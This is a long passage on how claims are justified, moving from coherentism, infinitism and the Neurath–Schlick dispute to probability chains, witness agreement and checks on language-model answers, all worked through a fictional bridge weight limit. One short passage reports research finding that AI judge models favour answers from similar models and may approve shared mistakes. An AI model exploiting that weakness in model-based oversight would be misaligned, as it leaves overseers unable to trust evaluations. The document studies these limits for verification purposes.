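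A system of claims can have all these virtues without being connected to the world. The Harlow bridge's inspection report, 12-tonne limit and warning to lorries all fit together, but the bridge is fictional. Someone could invent an equally tidy set of claims in which the limit is 40 tonnes, and coherence alone would give no reason to prefer either set. BonJour responded by giving a special role to beliefs that arise spontaneously, as when a person looks at something. Most coherentists make a similar exception, which brings them close to a modest foundationalism, and BonJour later moved away from coherentism.

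Peter Klein defended the remaining option, infinitism, in *Human Knowledge and the Infinite Regress of Reasons* (1999). Klein argued that a circle assumes what it is supposed to establish and that any stopping point is arbitrary, so reasons must go on forever without repeating. Klein answered the objection that nobody has time to give infinitely many reasons by saying that the reasons only have to be available, and that people give as many as the occasion demands.

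A harder objection is that endless chains are easy to build for false claims. Someone could argue that the Harlow bridge can carry 40 tonnes because it can carry 41, that it can carry 41 because it can carry 42, and so on. Every link is valid and no reason appears twice, but the chain implies that the bridge can carry any weight, which is false of every bridge. Klein could reply that these reasons are not available to anyone in his sense. But then the support that reasons give a claim would depend on whatever makes them available, not on the chain being endless.

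### Whether anyone can compare a statement with a fact

In the early 1930s, the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who wanted to rebuild philosophy on scientific lines, was divided over the problem that a coherent system of statements can be isolated from the world. Its members disagreed about what could test "protocol sentences", their term for sentences that record scientific observations. According to the New World Encyclopedia's *Protocol Sentences*, Otto Neurath had argued that a sentence cannot be compared with an experience or a thing. On this view, only other sentences can test a protocol sentence.

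In *Protocol Sentences*, Neurath (1932) described how scientists compare each new sentence with the system of sentences they already accept. If the two conflict, they can discard the sentence or change the system. This applies to observation records too. Neurath imagined a scholar called Kalon who writes with both hands at once. With his left hand, Kalon writes that he sees only a table in the room, and with his right, that he sees only a bird. At least one record must be discarded, but scientists can't tell which from the sentences alone.

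Neurath compared the process to a sorting machine that rings a bell whenever someone feeds it a sentence that contradicts earlier ones. The operator must then replace that sentence or rebuild the machine. He more famously compared scientists to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never bring it into dry dock.

Moritz Schlick replied in *The Foundation of Knowledge* (1934, translated in the collection *Logical Positivism*) that if agreement among sentences were enough for truth, a consistent fairy story would be as true as a chemistry textbook. He also imagined that every book and teacher agreed with one another but contradicted what he himself observed. Under Neurath's method, he would have to give up his own observations because they would be heavily outnumbered. Schlick would refuse, and exclaim "What I see, I see!" A driver would be in the same position if every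 document gave the limit as 12 tonnes but the sign in front of her read 7.5 tonnes.

Schlick used an example from his guidebook, which stated how many spires a certain cathedral had. He thought he could test this statement by looking at the cathedral. *Hidden Agendas*, a paper on the dispute, reports that Neurath, Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel allegedly found "detestable metaphysics" in comparing the statement with the cathedral.

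Schlick explained what happens at such a moment by describing what he called confirmations, such as "here two black points coincide". A person can understand a confirmation only while attending to the thing it points to, so understanding it and finding it true happen together. The confirmation lasts only for that moment. Once the observer writes "M. S. saw two points coincide on 9 April", the sentence is a hypothesis like any other, because the observer may have misremembered or miswritten. Schlick accepted that science cannot rest on confirmations. He thought that predictions lead to confirmations, which show whether the predictions were right.

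Neurath was right that whatever enters a grounding chain has to be a sentence, and that the record of an observation can be wrong. Schlick was right that consistency alone cannot decide between two consistent systems. Neurath's followers could reply that they meant the system containing the observation records that scientists actually accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vienna Circle* notes that Neurath, Carnap and Hempel admitted that they could not define science without referring to the practice of scientists "of our culture", which exasperated Schlick. He thought that trust in a statement depends on its origin. For example, people believe what geographers agree on because they know how geographers come to make such statements, and the agreement follows from that shared trust.

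In *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (1983), Donald Davidson agreed with Neurath that only a belief can be a reason for another belief. On this view, seeing the sign causes the driver to believe that the limit is 7.5 tonnes, but the sensation is not a reason for that belief. Davidson still argued that most of anyone's beliefs must be true. To interpret a stranger's words, a listener has to assume that the stranger is usually talking about the things that prompt those words, and is usually right about them. A person who was wrong about nearly everything to do with lorries would not have beliefs about lorries.

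If the argument works, a coherent system of beliefs can't be almost entirely false. But the argument doesn't show which beliefs are true, so a haulage firm that accepts it may still not know the weight limit on a bridge. It is also hard to apply to a language model, whose sentences about lorries come mostly from other sentences about lorries.

### How likely a claim is at the end of a long chain

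The American philosopher C. I. Lewis argued that if each claim in an endless chain is only probable given the next, the first claim's probability is a product of infinitely many numbers below 1 and so shrinks to zero. Bertrand Russell made the same argument in 1948. Hans Reichenbach wrote to Russell in March 1949 to point out a mistake, and Russell accepted the correction within weeks. Lewis was not persuaded, and in 1952 he doubted that anyone could prove that such a chain gives the first claim a probability above zero. Reichenbach died the next year without having proved it, but Atkinson and Peijnenburg have since supplied a proof.

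Lewis and Russell had overlooked that a claim can be true even when its support is false. Suppose that each year a clerk copies the limit on the Harlow bridge from last year's record. If last year's figure was right, the new one is right with probability *a* = 0.98, which allows for slips. If last year's figure was wrong, the new one is right with probability *b* = 0.08, because clerks occasionally notice an error and correct it. If last year's record has probability *q* of being right, this year's has probability:

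*p* = *a* × *q* + *b* × (1 − *q*) = *b* + (*a* − *b*) × *q*

As the chain grows, *p* settles at the value that this calculation leaves unchanged. Setting *p* equal to *q* and solving gives:

*p* = *b* / (1 − *a* + *b*) = 0.08 / 0.10 = 0.8

Each year the distance from 0.8 is multiplied by *a* − *b*, which is 0.9. The table compares a first record that was certainly right with one that was certainly wrong.

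| Copies made | Chance the latest is right, if the first was right | Chance the latest is right, if the first was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 8% |
| 5 | 92% | 33% |
| 10 | 87% | 52% |
| 20 | 82% | 70% |
| 50 | 80% | 80% |

After fifty copies, it hardly matters whether the first clerk had a proper measurement or made the figure up. Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this "fading foundations". They prove that it also happens when *a* and *b* vary from link to link, unless the links too quickly approach the case where each claim is true exactly when its support is true.

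That exception covers many proofs. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, each claim is exactly as probable as the one before it, so a doubtful starting point stays just as doubtful however long the chain. The formula can also give a low value. If *a* is still 0.98 but *b* is 0.005, the endless chain gives only 0.2, because the clerks almost never correct an error and their occasional slips accumulate.

The formula also doesn't show where *a* and *b* come from. Atkinson and Peijnenburg illustrate it with bacteria that inherit a trait from their mothers, and then with a fairy tale in which characters inherit the power to turn a prince into a frog. The arithmetic is the same in both cases. Biologists can count how many bacteria with the trait have offspring with it, but nothing outside the fairy tale supports its numbers.

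A foundationalist may conclude that *a* and *b* now serve as the starting point. Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply that *a* and *b* are a different kind of claim, because they state what to expect if something else is true, without asserting that anything is true. They also allow that people can question *a* and *b* and support them with further chains. The difference matters little to the haulage firm, because before it could rely on the 0.8, someone would have to find out how often clerks miscopy and how often they catch mistakes, by comparing records with a limit established in some other way.

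### When agreement counts as evidence

Lewis had more success with a question about witnesses. Suppose several unreliable people independently tell the same detailed story. Each report alone may deserve little belief. But a false witness could have told any of a great many stories, so they would be very unlikely to all invent the same one. Lewis concluded that their agreement can make the story very probable.

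Suppose the claim "the limit is 12 tonnes" has a probability of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, before anyone reports it. A witness is four times as likely to report 12 tonnes if that is the limit as if it isn't, so one report multiplies the odds by 4, which raises the probability to 0.5. Two independent reports multiply the odds by 16, which raises the probability to 0.8. If the second witness copied the first, the second report would match the first whether the claim was true or false, so it multiplies the odds by 1 and the probability stays at 0.5.

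A second witness who sometimes copies the first provides less evidence than one who works alone, but more than one who always copies. Suppose a witness working alone reports that the limit is 12 tonnes 80 per cent of the time when that is true and 20 per cent of the time when it is false. If the second witness copies the first half of the time and works alone otherwise, the chance that the second report matches a first report of 12 tonnes is 90 per cent when the claim is true and 60 per cent when it is false.

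| How the second report arose | The second report multiplies the odds by | Probability after both reports |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 4 | 0.8 |
| Copied half of the time | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Always copied | 1 | 0.5 |

Two reports are independent here if, once the true limit is given, one report doesn't change how likely the other is. Logicians and statisticians call this conditional independence. Independent reports can still be related, since two honest engineers will usually report the same limit because they inspected the same bridge.

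Lewis also held that each witness must be at least slightly credible. BonJour thought instead that enough agreement among independent witnesses could create credibility where there had been none. Olsson proved in 2002 that Lewis was right if the witnesses are conditionally independent. A witness with no credibility is just as likely to give a report if it is false as if it is true, so the report multiplies the odds by 1, and even a hundred such reports leave the odds unchanged.

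Michael Huemer, who had earlier published an argument against BonJour, later doubted both conditions in the proof. He showed that agreement can raise the probability if independence and having no credibility are defined differently. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this shows only that the conditions allow such a rise, not that they produce one.

### Why a more coherent story need not be more probable

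If agreement is sometimes evidence, it would be useful to measure it. Philosophers have proposed several formulas. For two claims A and B, one divides the probability that both are true by the probability that at least one is:

P(A and B) / P(A or B)

Another, which Tomoji Shogenji proposed in 1999, compares the probability of both with what it would be if they were unrelated:

P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

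Two witnesses who both report "12 tonnes" score 1 on the first measure, and so do two who both report "under 20 tonnes". The second measure is higher when witnesses agree on something more specific. If the prior probability is 0.05 for "12 tonnes" and 0.5 for "under 20 tonnes", the first pair scores 20 and the second pair scores 2.

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in 2003 that no measure of coherence based only on the content of the claims can reliably pick out the more probable set. They described two sets of three claims, each claim reported by an independent and equally reliable witness. At one level of reliability the first set is more likely to be true, and at a higher level the second is. A measure that ignores reliability has to rank the sets the same way in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Olsson proved a similar result by another method. Coherence is still a useful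 guide, since computer simulations by Staffan Angere suggest that, on most proposed measures, the more coherent set is usually the more probable one.

Suppose the inspection report gives the Harlow bridge a limit of 12 tonnes, but drivers say a 40-tonne lorry crosses it safely every morning. Adding "builders strengthened the bridge after the inspection" reconciles these two claims and makes the story more coherent. But all three claims can't be more likely to be true together than the first two, as Klein and Ted Warfield pointed out in 1994 with a similar example.

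Bovens and Olsson replied that a claim usually comes with a report, which is also evidence. If a builder independently mentions the strengthening, all three claims together can be more probable than the first two were before the builder spoke. This reply doesn't apply when a language model adds the third claim only to make its answer consistent. Without a new report, the added claim makes the story less probable, even though it also makes it more convincing.

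### Asking a model the same question again

Mohri and Hashimoto scored a claim by how often it recurred when a model answered the same question again. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues turned this kind of agreement into a test for confabulation. They grouped answers that entailed each other in both directions, so that "12 tonnes" and "the limit is twelve tonnes" counted as one meaning, and calculated how widely the answers were spread:

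entropy = −Σ p(m) × log₂ p(m)

Here p(m) is the share of answers with meaning m, and the sum runs over all meanings. If all ten answers are 12 tonnes, the entropy is 0. If six are 12 tonnes, two are 10 and two are 7.5, it is about 1.37. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, the method scored a wrong answer higher than a right one about 79 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for a version that ignored meaning and 50 per cent for chance.

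Farquhar and colleagues aimed only at errors that change from one attempt to the next. An error that the model makes every time has an entropy of 0, as does a fact it has learned well.

Ludwig Wittgenstein described someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. Asking a model the same question ten times is slightly more useful, because its answers can differ, and at most one of several incompatible answers is right. Disagreement is therefore good evidence of an error, while agreement mainly shows that the model has a settled answer.

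### When different models make the same mistake

Agreement among different companies' models is weaker evidence than agreement among independent witnesses, because the models learn from much the same web pages and their developers often use similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one collection of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models picking at random from three wrong options would match a third of the time.

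Models from the same company shared more errors, as did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, likewise found that mistakes become more similar as models improve. It also found that models used as judges favour answers from models that resemble them. Such a judge may approve a faulty link because it would have made the same mistake.

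In this invented example, two models each answer 70 per cent of a set of four-option questions correctly. In the first column, their errors are unrelated. In the second, they tend to fail on the same questions, and when both are wrong they give the same answer 60 per cent of the time.

| Outcome | Unrelated errors | Related errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49% | 60% |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 3% | 12% |
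| Both wrong, with different answers | 6% | 8% |
| One right and one wrong | 42% | 20% |
| Chance that an agreed answer is right | 94% | 83% |

Agreement is still useful in the second column, where it raises the share of correct answers from 70 to 83 per cent. But a developer who assumed that the errors were unrelated would expect 6 per cent of the agreed answers to be wrong, when about 17 per cent are. Adding a third model that tends to make the same errors would help less than adding the second did.

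### Machine-written text as a source

One source can also depend on another without anyone noticing. In March 2023 The Verge reported that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, when asked whether Google had shut down its rival chatbot, Bard, wrongly answered yes. Bing cited a news article about a tweet in which Bard had told a user that it was already closed. Bard had cited a comment on the forum Hacker News that joked about it closing.

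Bing cited a real article. A reader who counted the article, Bard's answer and the forum comment would have found three sources in agreement. But all three originated in the joke, so the later statements did not change the odds that the claim was true.

The same thing could happen with the bridge's weight limit. A model makes up a figure of 12 tonnes, a haulage blog publishes it, and another model finds the blog in a search and cites it. A third model may later learn the figure in training. Someone who compares the second and third models' answers will find that they match, and may take the blog as further support.

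Copying without checking also changes the calculation for long chains. The clerks' records settled at 0.8 only because clerks sometimes corrected errors. If websites and models copy a figure from one another and nobody corrects it, *b* is close to zero. With *a* at 0.98, the probability that the figure is right then halves about every 34 copies and approaches zero, as Lewis feared. The latest copy doesn't show how many copies came before it, so a reader who wants to judge how reliable the figure is has to trace it back to its original source.

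### How people rely on accepted sources

People also check statements mostly against other statements, so it may seem unfair to hold this against language models. Hardly anyone who believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia has gone there to confirm it. Kekatos and colleagues cite Lucas Graves, who studied American fact-checking organisations from the inside. Graves found that professional fact-checkers establish what is true by reconciling a claim with a web of accepted sources, rather than by comparing it directly with the world.

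This supports Neurath's description of how people use sentences, but fact-checkers do not treat all sentences alike. When they examine a photograph, they ask where it came from and who took it, when, where and why. Their international code of principles also requires them to describe their sources in enough detail for readers to repeat the check. Schlick observed that people who rely on an accepted source usually have some idea of how its statements are produced. For example, a fact-checker who accepts an unemployment figure from a statistics office knows that the office surveyed households to get it.

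Philosophers disagree about whether a person needs to know how reliable reports are before believing what someone says. David Hume thought so, because in his view testimony is evidence only if experience has shown that reports usually match the facts. Thomas Reid thought that people are right to trust what they hear unless they have a reason not to, and that children could learn almost nothing otherwise. In *Testimony* (1992), C. A. J. Coady argued that nobody has checked enough reports to meet Hume's standard, because most of what people know about the reliability of reports also comes from other people.

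Reid's position is harder to extend to language models. Reid thought that people are naturally disposed to trust what others say, and that most speakers naturally tell the truth unless they have a motive to lie. More recent defenders, such as Tyler Burge, argue that an intelligible statement presented as true normally comes from a rational source. But a model can produce an intelligible statement about the Harlow bridge merely because similar sentences are common, so intelligibility is a weaker sign of a good source than it used to be.

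Hume's demand is easier to meet with a model than with most people, because a model will answer any number of test questions. The haulage firm could ask it for the limits on 50 bridges along the firm's usual routes and compare the answers with the signs. If 48 were right, the firm would have a reason to trust the model about another bridge of the same kind, but much less reason to trust it about a small bridge that hardly anyone has written about.

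## How a chain can end in a measurement or a test

Comparing a model's answers with 50 road signs gives the haulage firm evidence that does not come from the model. But a road sign is still a statement, and the council could have put up the wrong one. The firm can also look for evidence that depends more directly on the bridge. The table lists five places where a chain could end, very roughly in order of how directly each depends on the world.

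| Where the chain ends | At the Harlow bridge | What software can check | What the firm still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A document | The inspection report | The report exists and contains the figure | The inspector was right, and nothing has changed since |
| A cell in a data table | The council's table of weight limits | The answer repeats the value in the cell | Whoever filled in the table was right |
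| A signed instrument record | A log from a sensor on a girder | Nobody has altered the log since the sensor signed it | The sensor works and is in the right place |
| A program that someone runs | A calculation of the limit from the bridge's dimensions | The same program and inputs give the same result | The inputs and the formula fit this bridge |
| A physical experiment | A load test | The readings stayed within bounds set in advance | The set-up was sound, and later lorries will resemble the test lorries |

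### References to documents that do not exist

Language models sometimes produce correctly formatted references to papers that don't exist. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) reports that the organisers of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, rejected 647 submissions without full review because of fabricated references. *MuninAI* (2026) cites an audit's estimate of about 146,000 such references in preprints and journal articles from 2025.

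Software can catch many of them. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts the title, authors, venue, year and identifier from each reference and compares them with records found on the web and in scholarly databases. A reference passes only if every field agrees, with some tolerance for differences such as name formats. The researchers tried several systems on two sets of references. The first had 3,586 correct references and 2,500 that the researchers had altered or invented. The second came from existing papers and had 2,889 correct references and 467 wrong ones.

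| System | Wrong references caught, first set | Correct references flagged, first set | Wrong references caught, existing papers | Correct references flagged, existing papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
| GPTZero, a commercial checker | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |

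GPT-5.2 flagged none of the correct references in the first set but almost half of those in the second, although Shi and colleagues describe the results on the two sets as consistent. The difference may arise because the first set's correct references came from official bibliographic entries, while references in existing papers are often incomplete. Even with CiteAudit, about a quarter of the references flagged in existing papers were correct.

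A "wrong" reference in these tests may be a real paper with one author missing, so the figures don't show how well each system detects nonexistent papers. The systems also don't check whether a paper supports the claim that cites it. They could confirm that the Harlow inspection report exists even if the report gives no weight limit.

### Right answers with the wrong passage

To check whether a source supports a claim, a reader needs to find the relevant passage, which may take a long time in a long report. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about PDF documents averaging 41 pages. The models had to answer each question and give the coordinates of a box around the text, table or image that supported the answer.

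The researchers identified the crucial items by hiding them one at a time from a strong model. An item counted as crucial if the model could no longer answer without it. A model earned credit for a question only if its answer was correct and its boxes either covered enough of the crucial items or, according to a judge model, supported the answer in some other way.

| Model | Average score for answers, out of 100 | Questions with a correct answer and a correct source |
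|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5% |

The first column averages partial marks, so subtracting one column from the other does not give the share of right answers with wrong sources. But the first three models answered about equally well and differed greatly in how well they cited. Slightly misplaced boxes explain little of this difference, since they accounted for at most 5 per cent of failures. The box was far more often on the wrong page or around the wrong item.

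Ma and colleagues removed every question that one large model could answer without the documents, so the models they tested probably found most answers in the documents and then cited something else. This fits van Dort and Heuss's evidence that citing may be partly separate from answering.

A wrong box is at least easy to notice, because software can cut out the marked area and display it beside the answer. In one of the published examples, Qwen3-VL-235B answered correctly, but the areas it marked were blank or incomplete. A reader who saw a blank rectangle beside "the limit is 12 tonnes" would know without opening the report that the citation had failed.

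### Copying the value from a data cell

When the source is a table, software can insert the value so that the model cannot misquote it. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes one such method, called SymGen. The model writes the name of a cell, such as `harlow.limit`, instead of a number. The software then replaces the name with the cell's contents and links the number to the cell, so a reader can point at the number and see where it came from.

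The model can still name the wrong cell. The researchers checked 20 summaries of basketball games, whose tables contain many similar numbers, and judged more than 99 per cent of the references correct with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also tried adding references afterwards by searching the table for each value in the text, but this was right less than half of the time because a number such as 30 can appear in several cells.

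Sixty people then looked for errors in four summaries each, two with links and two without. The researchers had introduced an error into some of the summaries by slightly changing one number. With links, people took 20 per cent less time and felt 5 per cent more confident, but they were no better at spotting errors.

SymGen protects only the inserted values. If the model writes "the limit has risen to 12 tonnes", the 12 comes from the council's table, but "has risen" comes from the model. The unit can also be wrong, since a column headed "tons" might use American short tons, and 12 of those are only 10.9 tonnes.

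### Signed readings

People usually type the values in a table, but an instrument can record them directly. Some instruments also sign their records. The instrument calculates a short code from the record and uses a secret key to turn that code into a signature. Changing even one digit of the record would almost certainly change the code, so anyone with the matching public key can check whether the record still matches its signature.

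A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the record since the holder of the key signed it. It can't show whether the reading was right. Suppose a strain gauge, which measures how far metal stretches, records a stretch of 300 parts per million in a steel girder as a lorry crosses the Harlow bridge. An engineer can multiply this by the stiffness of steel to get the stress:

0.0003 × 210,000 = 63 newtons per square millimetre

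Ordinary structural steel starts to deform permanently at roughly 250 megapascals, so the result looks reassuring. But the signature would still be valid if the gauge had come loose or the stress were higher elsewhere in the girder. It would also be valid if engineers had fitted the gauge after the bridge was built, in which case the reading would leave out the stress from the bridge's own weight.

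### Programs

Running a program is a direct test of a claim about it. If a model claims that a function returns 7 for a certain input, anyone can run the function on that input and check. However, a successful run covers only that input, and the function may still fail on others.

For a claim about the bridge, running a program only performs a calculation. Suppose a program treats a lorry as a single weight in the middle of a simple beam. It then calculates the heaviest load from the beam's spare resistance to bending, here 400 kilonewton-metres, and its length, here 10 metres:

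heaviest load = 4 × 400 / 10 = 160 kilonewtons, or about 16.3 tonnes

If the beam is really 12 metres long, the answer should be about 13.6 tonnes. Rerunning the program with the wrong length will give 16.3 tonnes every time.

Running a program prevents slips in arithmetic, but it can't correct a wrong choice of calculation. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 200 school mathematics problems in which other researchers had replaced a number with a much larger one. It solved 64 per cent by writing out its reasoning, 75 per cent when SymGen did the calculations, and 79.5 per cent when it wrote a complete program. All three methods scored 95 per cent on the original problems, which had smaller numbers. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones make fewer mistakes both in arithmetic and in choosing calculations.

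### Testing the bridge

In a load test, engineers drive lorries of known weight onto the bridge, measure how far the deck sinks, and check whether it springs back. Suppose it sinks 2 millimetres under 4 tonnes, 4 under 8 and 6 under 12, and recovers each time. Under 16 tonnes it sinks 11 millimetres and stays 1 millimetre low afterwards. Somewhere between 12 and 16 tonnes, the deck stopped sinking in proportion to the load and recovering fully, so the engineers should stop the test.

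This result does not depend on the inspection report, so a typing error in the report can't affect it. It would also reflect any strengthening since the inspection, even if nobody recorded it. But the test still relies on other claims. As the physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906, an experiment never tests one hypothesis alone. If the deck appears to sink too far, the bridge may be weak, the sensor may have slipped, or the lorry may weigh more than is listed in its papers. Engineers can check these possibilities separately, for example by weighing the lorry again.

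Successful crossings of a bridge are weak evidence that the risk of failure is very small. If *n* similar crossings all succeed, the chance of failure could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After 300 crossings, that is 1 in 100. It would take about three million successful crossings to show, without other evidence, that the chance is below one in a million. Engineers therefore base their conclusion on both a few tests and calculations about the structure.

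### Testing new proteins

Protein design also combines argument and test. Many drugs work by binding (attaching) to a particular protein in the body, and researchers want to design new proteins that bind to a chosen target. Each design amounts to a claim that the protein will bind to its target.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence that designed proteins bound to five targets. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins, then specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9 per cent) bound to their targets, including at least one for each target.

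The researchers needed the laboratory tests to learn which designs worked. All 322 had passed the screening, which gave some reason to expect each of them to work, but the tests detected no binding in 287. The researchers knew of no argument that would have picked out the other 35. If they had, they could have sent only those for testing. They also could not have looked up the answer, because the designs were new.

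The result applies to the whole procedure, including the specialised models, so it does not measure GPT-6.2's contribution alone. RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, had a success rate of 19 per cent in its original paper, but differences in targets or screening may explain some of the gap. Binding is also only an early step in developing a drug.

In a second round of tests, the researchers modified antibodies and nanobodies, which are smaller relatives of antibodies. They detected binding for 128 of 182 redesigned nanobody sequences and 179 of 272 antibody fragments. These rates are much higher, probably because the starting proteins already bound to something.

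OpenAI's newest internal model also beat RFdiffusion on a computational test, with 43.7 per cent of its designs meeting the requirements compared with 27.8 per cent of RFdiffusion's. That chain ends in a program, and the first round showed that designs that score well in a program may still fail in the laboratory.

### Reading the result

A person or a machine can also make mistakes when reading a gauge or a photograph. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered between 96 and 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When they had to answer four related questions correctly four times each, their average score fell to 86 per cent.

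Visual perception errors accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Since 58 per cent of the questions included a picture, a question with a picture was roughly twice as likely to produce a wrong answer as one without. Extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. A model that misreads 7.5 tonnes as 75 can reach the wrong conclusion even if its reasoning from that figure is correct.

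People also misread things. On the questions that Kelly and colleagues kept, individual people were right 91 per cent of the time, below the best models' score on a single try. But each person answered only one version of a question, and the models had no tools to enlarge or measure a picture.

The gap between people and models was much wider in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which used tasks such as counting tangled loops or connected shapes. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent, while the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6 per cent and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5 per cent. These results date from July 2026, and newer models may do better. Following a crack across a photograph of a girder requires similar skills, so for now an inspector should check a model's work on that task.

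An observer has to put an instrument's reading into words before it can support a claim. "The deck sank 6 millimetres under 12 tonnes and recovered" describes what happened in the load test. "The bridge can carry 12 tonnes" goes further, because it also covers other days and other lorries. An observer who writes only the second sentence leaves out a link in the chain and the premise that the bridge will behave the same way next time.

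### Whether a model's words refer to anything

If a model writes the sentence, we can also ask whether its words are about the bridge at all. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, which they defined as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate. They thought, as Harnad did in his dictionary example, that more text would not help.

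"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes two people on separate islands who message each other through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It manages small talk well, but when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, it has no idea what to suggest, because it has never connected the word "stick" with sticks. Current language models answer such questions easily, so the example is no longer a good guide to what they can do. The paper's claim that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning could still be true, since giving a useful answer and referring to sticks may be different things.

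Coelho Mollo and Millière used theories of how mental states represent things to reach a different conclusion. On these theories, an internal state represents a thing if it carries information about that thing and evolution or learning preserved the state because the information was useful. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training on people's ratings can meet these conditions, because people reward answers that are true of the world. They think cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding.

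In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen suggest that a model's words may refer to things because of the words' history. They use Saul Kripke's example of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Many people's only belief about Peano is that he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic, which Richard Dedekind actually discovered. Those people still refer to Peano when they use his name, because they learned it from others, who learned it from others, in a chain that goes back to Peano himself. A model learned the name from text that such people wrote, so its use of the name may belong to the same chain. Ants that happened to trace the name in sand would have no such connection. It is still unclear whether a model takes part in a language community in the right way, which may require an intention to use words as other people do.

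Quigley and Maynard measure grounding with an audit of a system at a particular task and in a particular setting. The audit asks whether:

- the system itself connects words with meanings, and preferably learned to do so, instead of relying on an outside interpreter;
- individual words keep their intended meanings as the system processes them;
- the system's interpretation matches what the speaker meant;
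- the system's internal states developed because they led to success at the task;
- small disturbances, such as typing errors, change the interpretation only slightly;
- the system can interpret new combinations of familiar words.

Quigley and Maynard conclude that human language meets all of these conditions. Language models match people's meanings well in tasks that involve only language, and cope with some disturbances. But for tasks in the physical world, Quigley and Maynard hold that a model's internal states have not developed through success unless the model has interacted with the world. A model could therefore do well when audited on answering questions about bridges but badly when audited on guiding an inspection robot across one. Coelho Mollo and Millière would probably give more credit to training on ratings, so part of the disagreement is whether people's judgements can substitute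 for the model's own contact with the world.

The haulage firm can use a well-supported answer without settling this dispute. Its staff understand the sentence "the limit is 12 tonnes" because they know English, and they can check it against the report or a load test. They can also understand and check the number on a weighbridge display, though hardly anyone thinks the display understands it. The Peano example also shows that a claim can refer to someone and still be false, since people can refer to Peano while being wrong about him.

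The dispute matters more to someone who wants to treat the model's answer as testimony, because Burge's argument for trust requires a rational source, and a system whose words refer to nothing would hardly count as one. It could also matter if two bridges were called Harlow and nothing in the model or its sources determined which one the answer was about. The firm would then have to identify the bridge on its own, perhaps from a reference number in the report.

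### Claims that tests cannot settle

For some claims, no measurement or test is available to end the chain. One example is "a 30-tonne lorry crossed the Harlow bridge in March 1987", because nobody can repeat that crossing. A load test could show that the bridge can carry such a lorry today, but evidence that the crossing happened has to come from traces, such as a photograph or a driver's log. If none survives, the claim may never be settled.

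A forecast can be tested only when the time it describes arrives, so nobody can observe before 2040 whether the bridge will still carry 12 tonnes that year. Until then, engineers can measure how fast the steel is rusting and check how accurate earlier forecasts by the same method were. Both kinds of evidence help only if conditions such as traffic and weather stay similar enough, and the claim that they will is also a forecast.

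Waiting would not settle "the council should close the bridge" either. Measurements can establish the risk of collapse and the length of the detour, but as David Hume pointed out, facts alone don't entail what anyone ought to do. The argument also needs a premise about how much risk is acceptable for a shorter journey. A survey could measure how many residents accept that premise, but it would not show that they are right to accept it.

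The word "safely" in the original bridge answer implies a judgement of this kind. If the firm replaces it with "with less than a one-in-a-million chance of collapse", engineers can estimate the chance, but people still have to decide whether one in a million is low enough.
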